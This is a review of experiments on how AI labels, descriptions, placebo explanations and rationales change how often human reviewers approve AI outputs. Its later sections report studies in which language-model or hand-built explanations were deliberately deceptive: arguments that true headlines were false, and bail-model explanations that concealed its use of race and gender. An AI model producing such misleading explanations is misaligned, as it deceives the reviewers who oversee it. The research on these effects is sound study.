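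In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed the eight-fact model's predictions to about 200 people under the heading "Model" and to about 200 others under the heading "Human Expert". The heading did not significantly change how close people's final prices were to the predictions, or how far people moved from their first estimates. The researchers think an effect might have worn off as people became familiar with the predictions over twelve apartments. The experiment is only a weak test of whether seeming human matters, because nothing except the heading was human-like.

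In a much larger experiment with professionals, the label did matter, but only in one direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could add up the fair mark. For some teachers the fair mark was 8, which made the 5 too harsh, and for others it was 2, which made the 5 too generous. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an algorithmic grading system, and asked the teachers what mark the work deserved.

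When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 points if it came from the algorithm. So the teachers corrected less of the error when they thought a machine had made it. Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. The raw averages differ by 14%. When the 5 was too generous, the averages were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for the algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

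Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh algorithm but not to the generous one because harshness comes across as competence. In their statistical analysis, the grader's perceived ability appears to be the main channel. This explanation fits poorly with their own data, in which teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague whether the mark was harsh or generous. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking the work, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

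These cases were not borderline either, since the fair mark was three points away and the list revealed it. The label had a larger effect among humanities teachers (0.53 points) than among science and mathematics teachers, for whom it was close to zero. This would make sense if people defer more when the standard is looser, but comparisons between subgroups are much less certain than the main result. Goulas and colleagues propose testing smaller errors and marks near a pass–fail threshold, which would be closer to borderline decisions.

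Doctors reacted to an AI label in the opposite way. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to assess written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a test result. Some saw the result labelled as an AI prediction, and others saw it labelled as the result of a dipstick, a chemical test strip common in such clinics. The accuracy was the same, but the physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it.

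An AI label increased deference to harsh marks, reduced it for medical tests, and made no clear difference to house prices or generous marks. The alternative to AI was different in each case, so the label's effect on approval can only be described relative to what it replaces. A colleague who gets an easy piece of marking wrong may not seem a strong authority, while doctors have used dipsticks for years.

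Even the word used for the technology could matter. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, compared ten terms that researchers had used for much the same thing, including "algorithm", "robot", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model". In two studies, with 397 and 622 people, the term affected how complex people thought the system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. The studies measured opinions about systems and did not test whether people would approve more outputs from an "artificial intelligence" than from a "computer program". Still, the results are a reason to be careful when comparing experiments that used different words.

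### How the decision came about

Some descriptions explain how a decision was made, such as who took part and who checked the result. Experiments on these descriptions measured the opinions of people who were not involved in the decision, but they can be used to compare the effect of the description with the effect of the decision itself.

For *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues started with 58 Facebook posts that might break the site's rules and picked nine on which people disagreed strongly about removal. They showed each of 93 Facebook users four posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. They randomly chose both the decision and its supposed source, which was a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users.

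Participants rated the legitimacy of each source on five questions, for a total between 5 and 25. The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 higher than the jury. Whether people agreed with the decision mattered far more: scores differed by about 7.4 points between those who most disagreed and those who most agreed. There was no sign that a more respected source softened the reaction to an unwelcome decision, although a study of this size could have missed a modest effect.

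Descriptions may still matter in borderline cases. Pan and colleagues' posts were borderline because people disagreed with each other about them, but many participants may have had firm views. Someone with a firm view has little need to know who made the decision, whereas an undecided reviewer has nothing else to go on.

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that procedure mattered even less. They told 579 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, about a new algorithm that decided who would get a valuable qualification. The description varied in who had built the algorithm, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, how much the organisation published about it and whether staff reviewed its decisions. Each worker then received a pass or a fail, assigned at random.

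Failing lowered the workers' ratings of the algorithm's fairness by about one point on a seven-point scale. The differences in procedure had no significant effect on average, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. Unlike a loan officer, the workers had a personal stake in the outcome.

But the description did matter when workers also saw evidence of a fault. Some workers saw a table in which the algorithm made many more errors for women than for men, and more for some races and age groups than for others. The table lowered their fairness ratings by about one point more if an outside company had built the algorithm than if the organisation's own staff had. Unequal error rates also lowered ratings more when the organisation published details of how the algorithm worked. A description might therefore have little effect by itself and still change how much weight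 people give to an error. That could be the more important effect for a reviewer who is meant to catch errors, but this experiment measured only opinions about fairness.

### When a description is evidence

Chu and colleagues call the effect they found a bias, but there is a good objection to that word. A large company's neural network will often judge text better than one student's decision tree, and computer science students have reason to know this. When people know nothing else about a system's accuracy, a description is evidence they should not ignore. The description in this experiment was false because the researchers made it so, not because the students reasoned badly.

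The loan officer's case shows how much a description could reasonably change. Suppose the officer has read an application and formed a view of how likely it is that a refusal would be right. The model then recommends refusal. Let *a* be the share of cases that the model gets right, and assume that it is equally accurate for good and bad applicants and that its errors have nothing to do with the officer's. By Bayes' rule,

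odds that refusal is right = officer's own odds × *a*/(1 − *a*)

An officer who believes that the model is right 70% of the time should multiply their prior odds by about 2.3. If a more impressive description leads the officer to believe that it is right 90% of the time, the multiplier should be 9.

| Officer's own estimate that refusal is right | After the recommendation, if the model seems 70% accurate | If it seems 90% accurate |
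|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 32% |
| 20% | 37% | 69% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% |

If the officer approves any refusal that is more likely right than wrong, the better description reverses the decision only in the second row. More generally, it reverses decisions where the officer's own estimate lies between 10% and 30%. In these cases, the officer was inclined to override the refusal, and the better description leads them to approve it.

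On the log-odds scale, the better description adds the same amount (1.35) to every row. This is a pure increase in leniency, and it is correct if the model really is 90% accurate. So a description can make reviewers more lenient without biasing them. To show bias, an experimenter needs to know how much more lenient the description should have made them.

The simplest approach is to give people the same information in different words, which should make no difference. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to choose one of three systems for use in medicine, hiring, lending or criminal justice. The more accurate systems were less transparent. Half the participants saw accuracy rates of 75%, 85% and 95%, and half saw the equivalent error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%. The wording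 changed how trustworthy people thought their chosen system was, but not which system they chose.

Choosing a system is different from approving its outputs, but Hunsicker and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that did measure acceptance. In both, people accepted more of a system's recommendations after reading that it was right 80% of the time than after reading that it was wrong 20% of the time. This is the clearest sign of undue influence from a description, because the two statements are equivalent. (A participant might take the mention of errors as a hint that something is wrong with the system, which would make the reaction a little less unreasonable.)

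Kim and Song (2020) found that acceptance was highest among people who received no information about accuracy. Perhaps these people assumed that the system was nearly perfect. If so, leaving out the description doesn't give a neutral baseline, and reviewers given an honest accuracy figure could be less lenient than reviewers told nothing.

Huang and colleagues instead kept the accuracy the same and changed only the label. The doctors had no good reason to discount the AI by 41% if they believed it was as accurate as the dipstick, but some discount was reasonable if they doubted its accuracy because they had never used it. Such an experiment therefore needs to ask people how accurate they think each source is. Chu and colleagues asked about trust and perceived competence, but not for an estimate of accuracy to compare with the students' behaviour.

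Reviewers are easier to call biased when they can work out the right answer themselves. A teacher who has counted four correct answers out of five knows that the fair mark is 8, so it no longer matters who proposed a 5 or how accurate they usually are. The grading experiment is therefore better evidence of undue influence than the interview experiment, even though its effect was smaller. The case of the overpriced apartments is less clear because nobody could calculate the right price, but the formula still should not have made people worse at noticing a third bathroom.

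When reviewers have some information of their own but can't be certain, researchers can compare how much the reviewers change their minds with how much the evidence justifies. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, applied such a standard to professional radiologists and found that they gave AI predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, and the table above is based on the same assumption. If the model and the loan officer both rely on the same payslip, the model's recommendation partly repeats what the officer has already seen, so the officer should change their mind less than the table indicates. Huang and colleagues found a similar error among the Danish doctors.

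Whether a description does harm is a separate question from whether the reviewer reasoned well. A description that made the radiologists follow the AI more might have brought them closer to giving its output the right weight, whatever its effect on their reasoning. An officer who reasonably believes a false description can still approve wrong refusals, which harm the applicants even though the officer's logic was sound.

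If people update reasonably, a description's influence should also fade with experience. Suppose one description leads an officer to expect 70% accuracy, another leads a colleague to expect 90%, and each gives that expectation about as much weight as ten past cases. After both see the outcomes of 100 more cases, of which the model got 80 right, their estimates should be 79% and 81%. If the colleague still approves many more recommendations then, the description is having more influence than it should. The students in Chu and colleagues' study never learned their correct scores, so they had no outcomes to weigh against the description. The loan officer gets no feedback on refusals either.

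A system description usually gives an impression of how good the system is overall, but most systems are less accurate on borderline cases. Suppose a model is right in 97.5% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones, and a fifth of all cases are borderline. Its overall accuracy is then 90%. If an officer is undecided about a borderline application and the model recommends refusal, the officer should be 60% sure that refusal is right, but will be 90% sure if they apply the overall figure.

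The error also affects which recommendations the officer approves. An officer who has the overall figure in mind approves a refusal whenever their own reading gives it more than a 10% chance of being right. For a borderline case, the threshold should be 40%. Refusals approved between those two figures are false acceptances more often than not, and they result from a true description. None of the experiments on descriptions tested whether reviewers allow for this.

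## Explanations that carry no information or false information

A description of a system can reasonably change a reviewer's mind, because it is evidence of how often the system is right. A placebo explanation is a reason that carries no information, such as "The system recommends refusal because that is what its calculations indicate." A loan officer who deferred to the system because of that sentence would be harder to defend.

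Placebo explanations can help show why explanations affect approval. An experiment can show everyone the same outputs while giving some people no explanation, some a placebo and some a real explanation. If the placebo contains no information about the decision but raises approval as much as the real explanation does, the rise in the placebo group can't come from such information. It is then natural to suspect that the real explanation works in the same way.

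Equal approval rates alone don't confirm that suspicion. The real explanation might raise approval of correct outputs and lower approval of incorrect ones, while the placebo raises both, and the overall rates could still match. An experimenter therefore has to count approvals of correct and incorrect outputs separately.

### The photocopier study

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). (Ellen Langer, a psychologist, is not the Langer of the papers on human oversight and on names for AI.) An experimenter in a New York university library approached 120 people who were about to use the photocopier and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, or "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter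 had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour | Agreed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 37.5% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 50% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 62.5% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for big ones. Ellen Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script in which they agree to a request if it comes with any reason, and that they start to listen to the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

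Many retellings of the study leave out its results for big favours. Mark Liberman (2009), in *Generalization and truth*, looked through papers that cite the study and found frequent misunderstandings of its results. Daniel Kahneman, for example, wrote that people had accepted almost anything in the form of an explanation.

Even the result for small favours rests on a difference of five people (14 out of 15 against 9 out of 15), which gives p = .08 in an exact test. The paper gets its significant result by combining the two groups that heard a reason. The contrast between small and big favours is also uncertain. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, estimates it at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 19. The experimenter also knew the hypotheses in half the sessions.

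The later evidence is mostly negative. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) reports three more experiments at copying machines, with 220 people. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were paying attention to the content. Folkes did not reproduce the original result, but the wording was different. Ellen Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the famous one. Heino and colleagues (2018) ran a less closely related test, summarised by the consultancy Irrational Labs, in which they texted teenagers to remind them to wear a motion sensor. Adding a reason, such as "because your participation is precious", had no reliable effect on how long they wore it.

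If the script account is right, empty explanations could sway sign-offs. A loan officer can approve a refusal with one click, however serious the consequences for the applicant, so approving it may feel like a small favour. But officers who expect to answer for their mistakes might treat it as a big one. No experiment on placebo explanations has tested this.

### Placebo text from AI systems

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the photocopier design to AI. They asked 30 people, all with an IT background, to use a diet app to plan meals for their mother. In the scenario, she wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and preferred to eat something else if that didn't affect the result too much. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebo explanations, such as a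 request for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read how the app used calories and nutritional values, and how certain it was of a recommendation.

The researchers mainly measured trust. On a five-point scale, the median response to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebo explanations and 5 with real ones.

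The choice of lunch is closer to an approval. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four people in each of the other groups. The researchers made this case ambiguous on purpose, so it is one of the few placebo results on a borderline decision. With ten people per group, though, the difference between the placebo and no explanation could be chance (p = .09 on an exact test). The placebo explanation also included a claim that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they seem to have believed that claim rather than merely responded to the form of a reason.

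Ooge, Kato and Verbert's *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (2022) found no placebo effect among 37 secondary school students, who used a mathematics website that recommended exercises and answered questions about their trust in it. Students who saw a real explanation, including a chart of how many attempts other students had needed, scored higher on a combined measure of trust than those who saw none. Students who read only that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation did not differ significantly from those who saw no explanation, and they gave the site the lowest median ratings of the three groups for competence and integrity. Again, the study mainly measured trust, and with 12 or 13 students per group, it could have missed a moderate effect.

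In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) had about 225 people rate how far they agreed with an AI's label for each of 60 blurred photographs. The label was right for 48 of the photographs. The placebo explanation was of the form "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy", while the real one mentioned a gold-coloured cup and a white base. The paper doesn't report whether either explanation raised agreement on average. It reports that people who were less comfortable with technology, or more prone to anxiety and low mood, agreed less when the AI gave an explanation than when it gave none. The placebo and the real explanation had similar effects in these groups, which is consistent with people reacting to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

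The most recent of these studies, Shymanski, Brue and Sen's *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), cites Pias and colleagues as finding that placebos strongly increase agreement, but the cited paper does not show this. It also summarises two experiments that suggest the effect may not carry over to machines. Liu (2021) found that placebo explanations increased trust when they seemed to come from a human but not when they seemed to come from a machine. Lee and colleagues (2022) found that placebo explanations made human moderators, but not AI moderators, seem less biased.

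Shymanski and colleagues' own experiment tested whether people learn from placebos. They had 189 people practise choosing the age at which someone should claim a US state pension, then take a test without help. During practice, some read useful feedback, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Others read placebos that only restated the answer, for example that claiming at 70 would bring that person the most benefit. The average test error was 2.5 years after useful feedback, 3.1 after placebos and 2.9 after no feedback text. People were equally satisfied with the AI whether they read useful feedback or placebos, but those who read placebos were no more satisfied with the practice session than those who read no feedback text.

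### Invented reasons for random predictions

An explanation can also be detailed but unrelated to how the system reached its output. Two experiments paired such explanations with predictions that were right only half the time, and their results differ.

In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), 80 people guessed from the lyrics and a 20-second clip whether each of ten old songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. They then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. Half also saw what the researchers call bogus explanations. For each one, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although the AI supposedly had no access to the music.

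Seven people who saw explanations followed the AI against their own first answer at least once, compared with ten people who saw none. This difference of three people is not significant, though it looks like the opposite of a placebo effect. On average, both groups switched in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. People with explanations reported somewhat more trust in the AI, but only 31 participants completed that questionnaire. The group with explanations had also done better and taken longer before the AI appeared, so its members may have had firmer opinions.

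Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues did find an effect in *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024). They asked 162 people to predict from a few facts whether a patient had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. Participants answered, rated their confidence, and then saw the system's prediction, which the researchers had generated at random. Half the predictions they chose to show were wrong. Some participants also saw an explanation with each prediction, such as a statement that 86% of people with similar values had a low risk of stroke, or a list of facts that would have changed the prediction if they had been different.

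When the system disagreed with participants, the odds that they switched to its answer were about twice as high if they saw an explanation (odds ratio 2.18, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). With explanations, participants were also more confident in their final answers and reported more trust in the system. The explanations were unfaithful because a random process had produced the predictions, but they described real records. Someone who learns that 86% of similar patients are at low risk has some reason to reconsider, so this experiment doesn't show that explanations sway people even when they carry no information.

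Prior opinions could explain much of the difference between the two results. Most people have a view on a song once they have heard it, but few know what a given level of dissolved solids means for drinking water. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) anonymised a task so that people had no strong intuitions about it. Participants agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% in the ordinary version. Spillner and colleagues suggested that their participants had become attached to their first answers. Such attachment can't explain the difference, because Sadeghi and colleagues' participants also answered first. It is also hard to reconcile with the same team's later experiment on student records, where people over-relied more after committing to an answer.

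How easily people can tell that an explanation is empty or false may also matter. Participants could judge whether a line of lyrics was likely to win votes, but nobody could check the 86% figure. Still, most of those who commented on the song explanations found them plausible, though several added that the AI had too little information. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) reports an even stronger reaction to a system that answered questions about videos. Its answers were equally accurate in every group, yet people agreed with it least when its explanations were poor, even less than when it gave none. The poor explanations made people less likely to accept its correct answers.

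These results could still be due to chance. The confidence interval in Sadeghi and colleagues' experiment only just excludes the possibility of no effect, and each group in the Eurovision study switched only about 16 times in total.

Sadeghi and colleagues also tested whether misleading explanations have more influence on people who are unsure. According to their model, the least confident participants switched 71% of the time without an explanation and 87% with one, while the most confident switched 10% and 14% of the time. As expected, the increase was larger for the least confident group, both in percentage points (16 versus 4) and in log-odds (about 1.0 versus 0.4), but the interaction between confidence and explanation was not significant. The researchers left out clear-cut cases, so they could not compare them with borderline decisions.

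### False claims about the case

Those explanations misrepresented the system. An explanation can also misstate the facts of the case, for example by citing a missed payment that never happened. A loan officer can check that claim against the file, but the file doesn't show how the model reached its recommendation.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments that true news headlines were false and false ones true. The 589 participants each rated 20 statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw the AI's verdict, either as a true-or-false label alone or with an explanation, and could revise their rating.

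A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A deceptive explanation added 0.32 and 0.72 points to these shifts, respectively, so the label alone accounted for about 70% of the total shift in both cases.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Honest explanations often confirm what readers already think, which leaves little to change, so this result doesn't necessarily show that lies are more convincing.

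The explanations also differed in whether they were logically valid, meaning that the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. For example, "Refuse, because the applicant's repayments exceed the limit" is valid even if the figures are wrong, but "Refuse, because the applicant recently moved house" is invalid unless some rule forbids lending to people who have moved. Among false headlines that the AI had called true, belief was 0.35 points lower when the explanation was invalid (p = .02). Deceptive explanations had raised belief by about the same amount, so invalid ones added little or nothing to the effect of the label itself.

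Invalid arguments that a true headline was false were no less persuasive than valid ones. Belief in these headlines was 0.31 points lower when the argument was invalid. The difference was not significant, and resistance to faulty logic would have raised belief, not lowered it. A bad argument may make people doubt the headline, whichever side the argument supports. If so, the result for false headlines isn't good evidence that people had spotted the faulty logic.

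People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation, and scores on a test of how well people resist intuitive but wrong answers did not predict who would be misled. As in the other experiments, the participants were members of the public with no responsibility for the outcome. Danry and colleagues also measured belief rather than approval, and they used GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models. Current models would presumably write fewer invalid arguments.

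In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, then wrote explanations that closely matched its outputs but replaced both attributes with correlated ones. People with legal expertise were much more willing to see the model deployed after reading such an explanation than after reading one that revealed its use of race and gender. Each explanation covered the whole model, so it was a system description. The experts reasoned well from what they had read, since a model that ignores race is more acceptable than one that uses it, but their legal expertise gave them no way to discover that the description was false.

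### Form, effort or a feeling of understanding

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a poor explanation might win approval. Reviewers may follow the script from the photocopier study, in which the form of a reason is enough. They may save effort by skipping their own check when the text looks like finished reasoning. They may also be subject to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how something works. Or they might simply believe the explanation and draw the obvious conclusion.

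The best way to isolate the effect of a reason's form is to add an empty "because" to an otherwise identical statement, as Pias et al. and Ooge et al. did. Neither study reports a general increase in agreement or trust. The nutrition study found such an increase, but its placebo also included a promise of a better result.

Saved effort is harder to assess as a cause, because none of these experiments varied how hard it was to check the AI's output. The photocopier study instead varied how much saying yes would inconvenience people. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues did vary the difficulty of checking, but with real explanations. If saved effort is the cause, a placebo explanation should have its largest effect when checking is slow and little effect when the answer is easy to verify.

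The evidence that the illusion of understanding exists is better. In the nutrition study, eight of the ten people who saw placebos agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data, although the placebos contained no information about it. Six of those who saw real explanations and two of those who saw none agreed. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Chromik and colleagues (2021) in which people, especially non-experts, overrated how well they understood an AI system after reading explanations of individual outputs. Their ratings fell after they took a test on how the system worked.

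But neither study shows that feeling informed leads people to approve more. People may decide to accept a recommendation first and say afterwards that they understood it. An experimenter could give some reviewers a short test on the system before they decide and see whether the placebo still affects them. The test would also make them more attentive, though, and get them to do some of the work they might otherwise have skipped. If the placebo effect disappeared, the test would be worth using, but the experimenter wouldn't know whether it had removed the feeling of being informed or the inattention.

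## Reasons given for a single decision

Most explanations of a decision name real facts about the case, which a reviewer can check and judge whether they support the recommendation. In most experiments so far, people who saw the AI's reasons agreed with it at least as often as people who didn't, but they rarely caught more of its mistakes.

### Advice, and advice with a rationale

The MIT Solve programme runs yearly competitions for start-ups that tackle social problems. It receives too many entries for its outside judges to review, so screeners first decide which ones to pass on to the judges. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues turned this step into a field experiment in 2024. They randomly picked 48 of the 531 entries to a health equity competition and had 228 people screen them, which produced 3,002 decisions.

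Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order. In the no-AI condition, they saw only the entry. In the recommendation-only condition, they also saw whether the language model GPT-4 would pass or fail the entry on each of five criteria. In the third condition, each verdict also came with a written rationale of around 200 words. An on-screen timer counted down two and a half minutes for each entry.

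The three factual criteria are whether the start-up has at least a prototype, whether the entry addresses the competition's question and whether technology powers the product. The other two, which MIT Solve's screeners regard as matters of opinion, are whether the application is complete, appropriate and understandable, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

The table shows how often the screeners' verdicts matched GPT-4's, calculated from the pass rates that Lane and colleagues report. Screeners in the "No AI" column hadn't seen GPT-4's verdict, so their figures show how often people and the model would have agreed anyway.

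| GPT-4's verdict | No AI | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation alone. Across all entries, agreement was 54% without AI, 73% with a recommendation and 75% with a recommendation and a rationale. Each condition had about 1,000 decisions, so the two-point difference could easily be chance. The rationale clearly mattered only when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of opinion, where it raised agreement by a further 12 percentage points (p = .006).

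Later accounts of the experiment tend not to separate these effects. The abstract of a newer version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), claims that explanations increase reliance, then reports that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with it. That figure matches the 19-point gap between no AI and a bare recommendation, so it is mostly or entirely the effect of getting any advice. In the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Léonard Boussioux, one of the researchers, says that the explanations significantly increased people's tendency to follow the AI, which fairly describes the bottom row of the table but not the whole experiment.

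The rationale's effect is easier to see in the number of rejections. Screeners passed 68% of entries without AI, 62% with a bare recommendation and 57% with a rationale. The earlier paper supports the drop from 62% to 57% with a test that compares all three conditions at once, which doesn't isolate the rationale. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives p = .02 for that drop alone, but each screener made many decisions, so the evidence may be weaker.

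### Why the matters of opinion moved

The bottom row is relevant to borderline decisions because competent screeners can differ on whether an entry deserves a judge's time.

The bare recommendation had already brought agreement on these entries to 44%. The same influence changes a percentage most when it is near 50%, so we should expect a larger change here even if the rationale had the same influence everywhere. In the units of the cut-off model, the rise from 44% to 56% is a shift of about 0.29. The same shift would have raised agreement with factual rejections from 82% to 89%, and agreement with passes from 88% to 93%, but neither rose at all. So the rationale seems to have had more influence on matters of opinion, beyond what the starting point near 50% would explain.

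This is some of the better evidence that reasons sway people more when the standard is loose, but Lane and colleagues analysed each kind of verdict separately and did not test the difference between them. They also couldn't assign the kind of verdict at random, because it depended on what GPT-4 found wrong with an entry. Entries with no prototype may differ in other ways from entries that are merely dull. The published rates imply that only about 17 of the 48 entries failed on a matter of opinion, so a few unusual entries could have produced much of the result.

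When GPT-4 gave reasons for a factual rejection, screeners who clicked around the entry more were more likely to override the rejection. For rejections on matters of opinion, Lane and colleagues think that screeners given a rationale felt less need to examine the entry themselves, while those given only a "fail" had to find out what was wrong. This is plausible, but the clicks can't establish it, because screeners who already disagreed with a rejection may have clicked around more to find support for their view.

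The effect was similar for experts and non-experts. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes all 228 participants as experienced evaluators, but only 72 worked for MIT Solve, had reviewed for it, or had some other tie to it. The other 156 were mostly students, including 113 from one undergraduate business course.

### The good proposals that screeners rejected

MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries, but unaided screeners were passing two-thirds of them, so more rejections were not bad in themselves. The researchers made GPT-4 strict for this reason, with a threshold of 75% confidence on each criterion, and it failed 28 of the 48 entries. Screeners who agreed with it more were therefore bound to reject more. If the researchers had made it lenient, the same readiness to agree would have let weak entries through.

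Whether the extra rejections help depends on which entries they affect. Suppose the AI rejects 100 entries on a matter of opinion, 40 of them wrongly. At the rates in the table, screeners would confirm 44 of the rejections with a bare recommendation and 56 with a rationale. If the 12 extra confirmations include weak and good entries in the same proportion as the full 100, about seven stop a weak entry and about five throw out a good one. (In the papers on this experiment, confirming a wrong rejection is called a false negative, because the entry should have passed.) To be an improvement, the rationale would have to shift the extra confirmations towards the weak entries.

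Nothing suggests that the rationales improved screeners' decisions. In the first version of the paper, outside judges rated the entries, and screeners given a bare recommendation chose better ones than screeners who also got a rationale or those who worked without AI. According to the 2025 version, both groups with AI did better than the group without it, but the rationale added nothing to quality and may have led screeners to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential. In the newest account, which agrees with the first, Wright reports that bare recommendations improved decisions but rationales did not, and that the rationales were "substantially increasing false negatives".

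*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post by the software firm Okoone, adds two details about this newest version. Four experts decided which entries should have passed, and people who saw rationales also let through fewer weak entries. Together, these results are what we would expect if people became more willing to accept rejections without getting better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

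The versions differ on whether screeners given a rationale did better than screeners with no AI, possibly because they describe the expert benchmark differently. In each version, screeners given a rationale did no better than those given only a "pass" or "fail". This second comparison is the relevant one for a bank or grant-maker that already uses AI recommendations.

### Reasons that give away a bad method

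An explanation ought to be most useful when the AI has decided for a bad reason. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed real cases of respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI model gave its own ratings, and a random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

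On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Those models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps did not restore it, even though the heatmaps showed that the model was relying on signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, to diagnose a lung disease.

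Few clinicians used the heatmaps to catch the error because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model, but not what the model inferred from them. A clinician had to notice that the highlighted bone has nothing to do with pneumonia, guess that the model was using it to estimate the patient's age, and then discard the rating. Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A loan officer who reads "Refuse, because the applicant is over 60" has a much easier job, since the sentence states the bad reason outright.

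In another experiment, the bad reason was easy to see, and people did react to it. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl (2024) had an AI system predict from short biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants saw which words the prediction rested on and then decided whether to override it. Some explanations highlighted words about the job, such as "research" or "schools", and others highlighted words about gender, such as "he" or "she". Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the prediction when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

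A method can look bad and still give the right output. A prediction that a woman is a teacher has a poor basis if it rests on the word "she", but she may still be a teacher. Participants treated the bad reason as a sign of a wrong answer, but it was not a reliable sign. If reviewers respond to how a method looks without getting better at spotting errors, they override right and wrong outputs alike. With a system that is right 80% of the time, raising both override rates by 4.5 points would lower accuracy by 2.7 points.

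Someone who overrides a decision because it rests on gender may be objecting to the method, whether or not the AI's prediction is right. A bank that refuses a woman partly because she is a woman has wronged her even if she would have defaulted. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who used an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override recommendations that would have made the most profit. If we score those overrides by repayment, we count a choice to give up money for fairness as a mistake.

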